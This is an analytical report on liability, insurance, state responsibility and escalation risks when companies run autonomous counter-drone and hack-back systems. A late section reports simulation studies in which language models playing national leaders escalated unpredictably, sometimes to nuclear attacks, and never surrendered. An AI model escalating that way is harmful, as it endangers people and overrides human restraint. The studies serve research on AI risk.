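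The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for the negligence of federal employees, with exceptions for discretionary decisions, combat and injuries suffered abroad. The act's definition of a federal agency excludes contractors, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) points out. If an American contractor wiped a German hospital's server by mistake, the hospital would therefore probably have no claim against the US government under the act.

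Errors by cyber-defense software mostly cause financial loss, which negligence law often does not cover unless someone also suffers injury or property damage, so contracts matter more. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 and sued for at least $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited what it owed. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. A third party whose server the software damaged would not be bound by that limit, but could not sue for breach of contract either.

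### Why autonomy makes fault hard to prove

The owner of a spring gun meant it to shoot whoever touched the wire, so the victim knew whose decision to challenge. With an autonomous system, the victim has to find an earlier mistake, such as a threshold set too low, a skipped test or a supervisor with too many screens to watch. Each may be a different company's fault, and that company usually holds the records.

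A clear error by the machine does not prove that anyone was negligent. Suppose the system attacks one in 500 harmless drones, while trained guards would attack one in 250. Choosing the machine was reasonable, so the operator may owe nothing to the owner of a drone it hits. To prove negligence, the owner would have to identify a further precaution that was available and worth its cost.

Causation is also difficult to prove. To show that a different setting would have prevented the shot, an expert may need to rerun the software on the original sensor data, which is possible only if someone kept both the data and the software version that was running. If a supervisor confirmed the shot after two seconds, the maker will also argue that the supervisor caused the accident.

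Courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, if such accidents normally result from carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. This inference is weak when three companies share control and even a carefully designed system makes occasional mistakes.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has responded to part of this problem with new rules on evidence in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, except free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

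Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product. A product meant to prevent damage may also be defective because it fails to do so. The maker of a counter-drone system could therefore face claims from the cyclist and from a resident injured by a drone the system should have stopped.

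The directive makes manufacturers liable, including the makers of defective components such as recognition software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer. A security company that puts its own brand on someone else's robot counts as a manufacturer. An operator may also count as a manufacturer if it builds its own system or substantially modifies an existing one, for example by fitting a net gun to a patrol robot.

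None of these companies can exclude its liability to the victim by contract, and a maker owes no less when a hacker contributed to the harm. A maker that controls its product's updates is also responsible for defects an update introduces and for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

The rules on evidence would help the cyclist in four ways:

1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as sensor recordings and test results. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
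2. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if she shows that the product broke a relevant mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned.
3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
4. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

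The maker can rebut each presumption. It will probably argue that one mistake in 500 decisions is not a malfunction. Courts will have to decide how much accuracy people near such a system are entitled to expect.

A maker can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may depart from this defense under certain conditions, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

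### What the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The cyclist could recover for her leg and bicycle, but the surveyor could not recover for his drone, nor could a company recover for a server that a defensive agent wiped. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly notes that businesses selling AI agents under their own brand must pay for harm to people but not for money their customers lose.

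The directive also does not cover an operator that merely uses a non-defective product badly. A developer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the directive may not cover AI agents that break into other companies' systems during tests.

Governments have until December 9, 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Poland had a draft, while France, which also lets some companies stop drones, had taken only initial steps. An EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so if a government misses the deadline, victims must rely on existing national law, which judges have to interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

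A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped more of these victims because it covered fault-based claims, including those by businesses. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. The Commission did not expect governments to agree on the proposal. It announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw it and published the formal notice that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

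The European Parliament argued about reviving the idea in October 2026. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act do not go to victims, and the act does not settle who must compensate a business for a wiped server.

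### American contractor defenses

Companies that work for the US government have an additional defense. In Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction (1940), a contractor built dikes in the Missouri River on the government's instructions and washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable because the government had validly authorized the work and the contractor had stayed within that authorization.

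Boyle v. United Technologies (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the contract required it to open outward. The Court protected makers of military equipment from design claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of dangers it knew about. By contrast, the Court said, if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can obey both the contract and state safety law.

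For many autonomous systems, an agency is likely to specify the performance it wants and leave the design to the maker. If an agency orders a system that stops 95% of hostile drones, for example, the maker decides how the system recognizes them and remains responsible for that choice. The maker has a better defense if the agency approved the exact software and settings after hearing about their weaknesses.

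In Saleh v. Titan (2009), a federal appeals court in Washington barred tort claims against contractors by Iraqis who had been detained at Abu Ghraib prison, because the contractors were integrated into combat activities under military command. Other appeals courts adopted similar rules, which could protect a contractor even if it had disobeyed the military.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army found that Fluor had let him walk around unsupervised and borrow tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him and suffered brain injuries, sued Fluor for negligence. Justice Thomas wrote that state law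 must yield only if the contractor's action can reasonably count as the military's own. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, so Hencely has not yet won.

The decision lets plaintiffs proceed if they show that the company departed from what the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*. An autonomous system's log may record such a departure, for instance if the system fires outside the area its orders allowed. If the system followed settings the military had chosen, the contractor still has a defense.

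Two months before Hencely, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in GEO Group v. Menocal that a company using the Yearsley defense has no right to appeal before trial. Detainees at an immigration center in Colorado had sued GEO, which ran the center, alleging that it forced them to clean without pay. GEO said it was following the government's instructions. The Court held that Yearsley provides a defense to liability rather than immunity from suit. Mann's *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal* explains that such a defense does not spare a company the costs of legal proceedings. Companies in the federal hacking program could therefore face a full trial even over an operation that officials had approved.

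Foreign victims now have less chance of winning damages in U.S. courts. In 2024 a jury found that CACI, which supplied interrogators to the Army, had conspired in the torture and cruel treatment of detainees at Abu Ghraib. It awarded each of three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict Abu Ghraib Case*. An appeals court upheld the $42 million verdict in March 2026. That June, however, the Supreme Court ruled in Cisco v. Doe that courts may not create new claims for violations of international norms under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law the men relied on.

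The appeals court threw out the CACI verdict on August 28. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts that the plaintiffs tried to save their case by comparing the company to pirates, because piracy is one of the few wrongs the statute still covers. CACI won because the federal claim against it no longer existed, not because of a contractor defense. Foreign victims of a contractor's machine will probably have to sue under state or foreign law, and Hencely makes such suits easier when the contractor disobeyed its orders.

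### Caps and immunity by statute

Congress also limited liability by statute when it passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage companies to develop anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security can "designate" a product or service, which limits the seller's liability to a specified amount of insurance, according to FindLaw's *SAFETY Act Provides Sweeping Liability Limitations for Qualified Anti-Terrorism Products and Services*. A higher level of approval, called certification, adds a government contractor defense. The U.S. Code also reduces a victim's award by any compensation from other sources.

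According to Unmanned Airspace, Dedrone was the first counter-drone company to receive a designation, which covers its radio sensors and control software. The designation's protections apply only to claims connected with an act of terrorism. They could help Dedrone if its sensors missed a terrorist's drone, but not if a customer relied on those sensors to bring down a surveyor's drone.

No court had tested the act's protections by late 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). After the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert, the hotel company MGM Resorts invoked the act because its security contractor had certification. MGM agreed to pay victims up to $800 million before any court decided whether the act applied.

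The Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would give owners of power plants and other designated sites much broader protection. Owners, operators and their authorized staff would face no civil or criminal liability for authorized action against drones, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct. Gross negligence generally means an extreme failure of care, so the cyclist would have no claim against the power company for an ordinary mistake. She could still sue the equipment's maker, which is not named in the bill's liability protection.

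The shield covers only action that the bill authorizes, which is action necessary against a credible threat. The surveyor could argue that the shield never applied because his drone posed no threat. A court might instead ask whether the threat looked credible at the time, and the bill does not settle which test applies.

### What each rule encourages an operator to do

An example with invented numbers shows how these rules affect an operator's choices. A plant's system fires 40 times a year, and one shot in 200 does $3 million of harm to the wrong party. The expected harm is 0.2 accidents, or $600,000, a year. Requiring a person to confirm each shot would cost $250,000 a year and prevent half the harm, or $300,000, so it is worthwhile for society as a whole.

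The table shows what a plant would do if it considered only its own expected costs.

| Rule | Plant's cost without confirmation | Plant's cost with confirmation | Choice | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $600,000 | $550,000 | Confirm | $0 |
| Negligence, with fault always proved | $600,000 | $250,000 | Confirm | $300,000 |
| Negligence, with fault proved in one case in four | $150,000 | $250,000 | Do not confirm | $450,000 |
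| Liability capped at $1 million per accident | $200,000 | $350,000 | Do not confirm | $400,000 |
| Immunity | $0 | $250,000 | Do not confirm | $600,000 |

The negligence rows follow a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, weighted by the probability of that harm. By that test, a plant is negligent if it skips confirmation. If it uses confirmation, it isn't liable for the $300,000 of harm that remains, so the victims bear it.

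Strict liability also gives the plant a reason to fire less often. The expected harm from each confirmed shot is $7,500, so the plant would not fire at a drone that threatened less damage than that. Under negligence, a plant that has paid for confirmation has no such reason.

Under negligence, the plant's choice depends on how easily victims can prove fault. If they succeed in fewer than about 42% of cases, skipping confirmation is cheaper. Making fault easier to prove, as the withdrawn European proposal would have done, could therefore change an operator's behavior without changing what counts as careless.

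Immunity with an exception for gross negligence would probably lead to the same choice as full immunity, because a court is unlikely to find a company grossly negligent for omitting a precaution that costs almost as much as it saves. Homeland Security could still make confirmation a condition of certification, and the plant would then need it under any liability rule.

### Insurance

A small security contractor with $1 million in assets and no insurance cannot pay more than $1 million in damages, much as if the law capped its liability at that amount. Insurance makes compensation more likely, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to defensive systems.

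American general liability policies typically exclude injury that the policyholder expected or intended. They make an exception for bodily injury from reasonable force to protect people or property, which could cover a guard robot that bruises an intruder. The exception often excludes property damage, so the insurer may refuse to pay for a drone that a plant destroyed on purpose. Many policies also exclude aircraft that the policyholder operates, which could rule out claims involving an interceptor drone. A plant would therefore need to negotiate special cover.

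That insurance would be worth little if the plant had no legal right to stop the drone, because insurers commonly exclude deliberate illegal acts and many courts refuse to enforce coverage for them. Insurance for hack-back has the same problem.

Cyber policies generally pay for the policyholder's own losses from an attack and for some claims by others, such as customers whose data was stolen. If a policy includes system failures, it may also cover losses when defensive software mistakenly shuts down the company's own network. An autonomous agent's entry into a supplier's server is harder to classify, because the insurer could treat it as an accident or as illegal access by the policyholder. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to review their cyber, product liability and technology policies before the new European rules apply.

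War exclusions create another gap in insurance coverage. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed losses of about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the exclusion required the involvement of military action and did not apply to a cyberattack on a non-military company. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court heard the case.

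Merck won partly because its policies used wording from an era of conventional war. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required new and renewed standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks, including those that significantly impair a state's ability to function. A company with such a policy may have to argue with its insurer over who was behind an attack when its defensive software has also harmed someone else.

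### The case for and against shields

The best argument for shielding operators from liability is that an operator bears the whole cost of a mistake but receives only part of the benefit of a successful defense. A power company that saves a substation spares a city from a blackout, but the residents do not help compensate a cyclist the company injures by mistake. If the company fears a ruinous claim, it may not fire even when firing would be better for everyone. Transmission companies on NATO's eastern flank have made a similar point in asking for clear rules on falling drones.

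Supporters of protecting military contractors from lawsuits add that a suit against the company can become a trial of the government's decisions. Justice Alito, dissenting in Hencely, expected Fluor to blame the Army for approving the bomber's employment. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of the dissent, soldiers might then have to testify about sensitive operations, and companies might become less willing to do such work. This concern is reasonable when a contractor followed orders but weaker when it ignored them. The veterans' group VFW (2026) welcomed the ruling because it lets injured service members hold negligent contractors to account.

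Public benefit is a clearer reason for public compensation than for immunity. If a city gains from a plant's defense, the city or the state can compensate the cyclist, who may gain no more than anyone else. The Senate bill would fund equipment for owners but not compensation for people their systems injure.

American nuclear law offers a model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners buy insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared pool. In return, the law limits their liability. In a serious accident they can also lose the right to argue that they were not at fault, in which case victims don't have to prove negligence to be paid. Owners of counter-drone systems could form a similar, much smaller pool.

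Congress could also make any immunity from liability conditional on the company producing the system's log. Under the Senate bill, a victim would have to prove gross negligence, often with evidence that only the company holds. The condition would give companies a strong reason to keep logs.

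## Whether private defense can draw states into conflict

When a company's system harms someone in its own country, the courts can usually settle the matter. Harm across a border can also become a dispute between governments, especially if the injured government believes that another state was behind it. The law of state responsibility has fairly precise tests for whether a state is responsible, but an angry government may respond before anyone has applied them.

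### When a company's act becomes a state's

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who work for the UN General Assembly, set out most of these tests in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of the rules on attribution as binding custom. Brazil said in 2021 that these rules also apply to cyber operations because no special rules exist for them, according to a collection of national positions from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia.

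A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Maddocks explains that the contractors who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib were personally liable under criminal law, but that this did not settle whether the state that hired them was responsible.

A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. Under Article 5 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, however, it is responsible when a company exercises governmental authority given to it by the state's law. The commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as an act of the state but whose ticket sales do not. The state is responsible even if the company uses its own judgment. Under Article 7, it is also responsible when the company exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions,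 as long as the company was acting in its official capacity. A French utility that jams drones under a government permit would probably fall under these rules.

According to the commission, a law that lets people in general use self-help or self-defense does not give them governmental authority. The 2017 hack-back bill would have been such a law, so Article 5 would not have made the United States responsible for companies that relied on it.

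Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for a company's conduct if the company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The control must extend to the particular operation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the contras did, because it had paid and equipped them without controlling each operation. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal accepted a looser test of "overall control", but the commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with individual guilt rather than state responsibility.

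Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct after the fact if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. The occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided that it should continue. Praise alone is not enough, so if a company hacked a Russian server, the president's applause would not make the hack an American act. It might become one if an American agency took over the company's access and kept using it.

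### A lone company, an American contractor and a Ukrainian crew

In 2010 The New York Times reported that Google had gained access to a computer in Taiwan while investigating an intrusion it had traced to China. No public evidence suggests that American officials ordered this, so the access was not attributable to the United States. The American government asked China to explain the original intrusion, but it did not adopt Google's response by doing so.

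By contrast, the White House memorandum requires the operations of a company in the federal hacking program to be "exclusively conducted on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government", which easily satisfies Article 8. The government also argues that this close supervision exempts participants from American computer crime law, so it could hardly tell another country that the company was acting alone. IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said companies would be protected only if they followed their directions with no discretion.

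A company that exceeds its approved plan may lose its protection under American law, while the United States may still be responsible under international law. Suppose officials approve the deletion of files on three servers in the Netherlands, and the company's software also wipes a fourth, which belongs to a clinic. If the company was exercising governmental authority, Article 7 attributes the extra deletion to the United States. If only Article 8 applies, the outcome depends on whether the extra deletion was incidental to the mission or happened while the government still had effective control. The commission explains that such control is enough even if the company ignored a particular instruction.

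The Netherlands would also have to show a breach of international law. Many European governments believe that such an operation can violate a country's sovereignty, but Britain does not accept a separate rule on sovereignty for cyber operations.

The Ukrainian air defense crews are the easiest case. A government resolution gives them their task, and the air force chooses their targets and decides when they fire, so their conduct is attributable to Ukraine under either Article 5 or Article 8. If they belong to the armed forces, neither article is needed. Ukraine would probably also be responsible for a gunner who fired without permission while on duty. Attribution makes little difference between Ukraine and Russia, which are already at war, but it would matter if an interceptor crashed into a house in Poland or Romania.

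### What states owe for private attacks

A state can breach international law even when an attack is not attributable to it. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court reasoned that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

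Lawyers use the term "due diligence" for a state's duty to try to stop attacks from its territory once it knows about them. If a Texas company hacked into a German hospital on its own initiative, the United States would not automatically be in breach. It might be in breach if Germany reported the attack and American officials did nothing to stop it. A law that permitted hacking back would create a diplomatic problem because the government would have given up its main means of stopping such attacks.

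Governments disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that it is, while Britain and Israel have expressed doubts. Chatham House (2026) reports that governments in UN talks have also stressed that no state should use private groups as proxies for cyberattacks. It wants governments to update the rules on private security companies in this area.

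### Why a company cannot take countermeasures

A state that suffers a wrongful act may respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act such as suspending a treaty obligation. Article 49 gives this right only to injured states. A company has no such right, even if it knows that a foreign intelligence service stole its customer files.

The conditions on countermeasures would rule out most revenge attacks anyway. A countermeasure must aim to make the responsible state stop and repair the harm, not to punish it. It must also be proportionate, involve no force and be as reversible as possible. The injured state normally has to demand first that the other state comply, and offer to negotiate. If it takes countermeasures against the wrong state, it is itself responsible for an illegal act.

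CCDCOE's *Scenario 05* shows how this could happen. A state traces attacks on its companies to another country and asks for help, but gets none. It then breaks into that country's networks and discovers that soldiers took part in some of the attacks. The discovery helps its legal case, but until then it was acting at its own risk.

The American hacking program is hard to justify under the law of countermeasures. Countermeasures respond to wrongful acts by states, but the program may target only groups that are not part of a foreign government, and officials presume that a group qualifies. The more certain officials are that a gang is private, the weaker their case for calling an intrusion a countermeasure against the country where the gang rents its servers. They could still make that case if the country had breached a duty of its own, for example by knowingly sheltering the gang. Otherwise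 they would need the country's consent, a plea of necessity, or an argument that the intrusion broke no international rule.

### The wrong target

Governments sometimes react before there is a legal finding. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), written by European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical and political attribution from legal attribution. A company may trace the machines used in an operation, and a minister may publicly blame a rival state on that basis, without either proving that the state broke the law.

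State-operated defensive weapons have already caused dangerous confusion. On November 15, 2022, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. For several hours, many people feared that Russia had struck a NATO member. Poland and NATO said the next day that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defense missile. A private crew with similar weapons could make the same mistake.

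Cyber operations have also hit the wrong machines. According to The Washington Post, American military specialists shut down an extremist web forum in 2008 that the CIA and Saudi Arabia were using to gather intelligence, and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. This annoyed allies but did not lead to a confrontation. No private company is publicly known to have brought two states close to armed conflict by hacking the wrong target.

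Critics of the federal program expect companies to make more such mistakes. Jason Kikta, a member of IST's panel, called it "farcical" to think that companies could identify attackers better than the National Security Agency. Lawfare argues that for-profit companies are likely to treat compliance as an inefficiency. A careful federal review could correct for both problems, but Nick Leiserson, another panelist, pointed out that it would use up the time private help was supposed to save.

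Even a correctly identified criminal may have powerful allies. CSIS reports that online scam compounds in Southeast Asia are thought to have ties to the Cambodian and Thai elites, or at least their tacit approval. A company that destroyed a compound's servers might cause a diplomatic crisis even if it hit the right target.

### A private act that looks official

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks. Some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who had advised them. Private individuals had done something that looked like the act of a state, and the incident ended harmlessly because officials investigated instead of retaliating immediately.

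Rafal Rohozinski's *Outsourcing Cyber War*, a SecDev opinion article that predates the August memorandum, warns of a much worse mistake, in which Moscow thinks a private American operation is aimed at a critical site whose disruption would undermine Russia's nuclear forces. He notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to such an attack.

Private defense can draw states into conflict, but few operations would carry that risk. A ransomware gang's rented server is unlikely to be involved in nuclear command, and the program's directors are not allowed to approve operations that are likely to kill people or amount to a use of force. Cooper and Chertoff read that limit as an attempt to prevent escalation. A company must also notify officials immediately if it comes to believe that an approved operation may exceed the limit. These safeguards depend on the company understanding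 what the server does, which a short period of secret surveillance may not reveal.

### Retaliation against the company or its country

Companies that attack criminals have suffered retaliation. In 2006 the Israeli company Blue Security ran a service that flooded spammers' websites with its customers' requests to stop sending spam. A spammer responded by flooding Blue Security with traffic. The company redirected its web address to its blog, and the traffic knocked out the blog's host, along with many other people's blogs. Blue Security shut down its service the same month. No government took part, but the exchange shows how quickly retaliation can harm bystanders.

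An attack on a company can also draw in its government. In 2014, North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures over a comedy about their leader, and the United States imposed sanctions on North Korea a few weeks later. The case doesn't show that private defense can provoke such an attack, because Sony had not hacked anyone. The United States would be more likely to respond if a state retaliated against an American company for its part in the federal program, because the company had been working for the government.

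States may also retaliate commercially. Rohozinski points out that the United States banned the Russian security company Kaspersky in 2024 because the Russian government could compel it to cooperate, and he expects other governments to apply the same reasoning to American companies that hack for the US government. To some extent this has already begun. In January 2026, months before the memorandum, Reuters reported that China had told its companies to stop using security software from several American and Israeli suppliers.

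One specialist told Defense One (2026) that the administration's approach was "strategically sound", but he expected it to provoke more attacks in the short term. He thought adversaries would change their tactics and speed up their operations in the longer term.

### Two automated systems responding to each other

There is no public case of two companies' security systems attacking each other automatically and drawing in their governments, but other software has got into similar loops. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set prices based on each other's. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's and the other at about 1.2706 times, so each round of changes raised the price by about 27%. A biology book about flies was eventually listed at $23.7 million.

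At that rate, a price of $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The booksellers' programs took about a day per round, so a person had time to notice. Two security systems that each responded within half a second would complete 52 rounds in less than a minute.

Such a loop can form only if each system does something that the other treats as an attack. Suppose a bank's system scans a foreign telephone company's server to find the source of an intrusion. The telephone company's system detects the scan and scans the bank in return, which the bank's system treats as a second attack. The exchange ends if either system blocks the other's traffic instead of scanning back. The ban on hacking back therefore reduces this risk, even though lawmakers adopted it for other reasons.

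Governments may build such systems too. In 2014 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden said that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which could automatically retaliate against cyberattacks. He warned that attackers could route their traffic through a third country, which the response would then hit. A simple precaution would be to limit how many times a system may respond to the same opponent before a person must review the situation.

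### Deterrence when nobody is sure who attacked

Supporters hope private operations will deter attackers. CSIS argues that the American program could help restore deterrence by sending a signal to hostile states as well as criminals. But a threat to retaliate works only if attackers expect the retaliation to reach them.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with one defender and several possible attackers. An attacker who gets an opportunity to attack decides whether to use it, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, which may point to the right attacker, point to the wrong one, miss an attack, or be a false alarm. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty attacker.

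With two possible attackers, A and B, the defender can use Bayes' rule to estimate who is guilty. Let *a* and *b* be how often A and B attack, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that their respective attacks leave a certain trace. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that A is guilty when the defender finds the trace is *ap* / (*ap* + *bq*).

If B becomes more aggressive, *b* rises and A looks less guilty. A then has less reason to fear retaliation, so it also attacks more often. One aggressive state can therefore encourage others.

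Better detection can also backfire. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the defender retaliates against A only if it is at least 80% sure that A is guilty.

| | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by A that leave the trace | 50% | 60% |
| Attacks by B that leave the trace | 5% | 30% |
| Probability that A is guilty, if both attack equally often | 91% | 67% |
| Does the defender retaliate against A? | Yes | No |
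| How often A must attack, relative to B, before the defender retaliates | 0.4 times | 2 times |

The new sensor detects more attacks by both A and B, yet A has less to fear. The trace used to point clearly to A, but now B's attacks often leave it too. A can attack almost twice as often as B before the defender becomes sure enough to act.

In the model, deterrence improves if the defender detects more attacks without making the attackers harder to tell apart, or if it has fewer false alarms. It also improves if the defender can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, as a company does when it programs software to strike back. But the best policy isn't always to retaliate more after every signal, and software that responds to every trace would often hit the wrong party.

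The model leaves out private companies, but they would probably make it harder for the defender to identify the attacker. If 50 American companies could break into foreign servers, a Russian agency investigating an intrusion would have 50 more suspects, and a third country could hide among them. Companies could instead help deterrence by sharing evidence that distinguishes one attacker from another.

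### War games, surveys and past incidents

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game in which 580 players acted as leaders of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command network might have a weakness. Others received a secret cyber weapon for attacking the rival's network. Fear of a weakness did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons, but it encouraged some to automate or delegate decisions. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's forces.

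Surveys suggest that ordinary voters put less pressure on governments after a cyberattack than after a bombing. Kreps and Schneider (2019) gave Americans descriptions of attacks that had the same consequences but used different methods. People were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack. Shandler and colleagues (2022) showed television reports of terrorist attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. The American program's limit on deadly operations is therefore well chosen, but an operation that accidentally shut down a hospital could still produce such support.

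Records of real incidents also suggest that states rarely answer cyberattacks with military force. Valeriano and Maness (2014) counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They involved only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals, and most were minor. A later version of their data lists 429 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Governments have usually responded with hacking of their own, sanctions or criminal charges, if they responded at all. In a rare exception, Israel bombed a building in Gaza in May 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

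A serious objection is that states controlled most of these operations, and their restraint does not show that companies would be equally restrained. A few agencies chose the targets, reviewed the risks, and knew which operations their rivals would tolerate. Cooper and Chertoff recall that a presidential directive in the United States required a thorough review across government until 2018.

The objection applies more to the attacker than to the victim, because the government that is attacked decides whether to escalate, whoever carried out the operation. The record is good evidence that governments seldom answer hacking with force. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) studied more than 1,800 cyberattacks during the conflict in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016, many of them by volunteer groups, which are less controlled than government hackers. They found little sign that the attacks affected the fighting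 or that hackers on the two sides were responding to each other. However, the two sides were already fighting, so the study cannot show whether volunteers could start a war.

The risk of armed conflict also depends on how many operations companies carry out. Even if none of the 429 recorded incidents led to an armed conflict, the true risk could be as high as 0.7% per incident (the 95% upper confidence limit, assuming the incidents were independent). At that risk, the recorded rate of about 20 incidents a year would lead to one armed conflict about every seven years, while 1,000 similar operations a year would lead to about seven a year. The real risk is probably far lower, particularly for operations against ordinary criminals, but the record is too short to rule out a danger that would become serious only at a much larger scale.

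### Language models in simulated crises

If companies let AI agents conduct operations, how the agents behave matters too. Researchers have mostly tested this by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, interact for 14 simulated days. One of the three scenarios began with a cyberattack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all of which are now obsolete. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks.

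Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven later models on the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, which uses 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models were also more likely to recommend escalation to the United States and Britain than to Russia and China.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of them, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

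A defensive agent on a company's network has very different choices from a president with nuclear weapons, and games about nuclear crises encourage nuclear moves. These studies are therefore weak evidence of how often such an agent would attack a foreign server. But if restraint varies this much between models, and with something as simple as a deadline, a company should retest its agent after replacing the model or adding a time limit.

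### The case for keeping governments out

Some specialists think private action can lower the risk of conflict. If a bank disrupts an attack by itself, neither government has to respond, and each can treat the matter as crime. Hoffman and Levite (2017) argued in *Private Sector Cyber Defense* that carefully limited private measures might stabilize cyberspace, drawing on the example of armed guards on merchant ships. Alexei Bulazel, a White House cyber official, said in 2025 that "not responding is escalatory in its own right", according to SecDev. His argument supports responding, but not necessarily by private companies.

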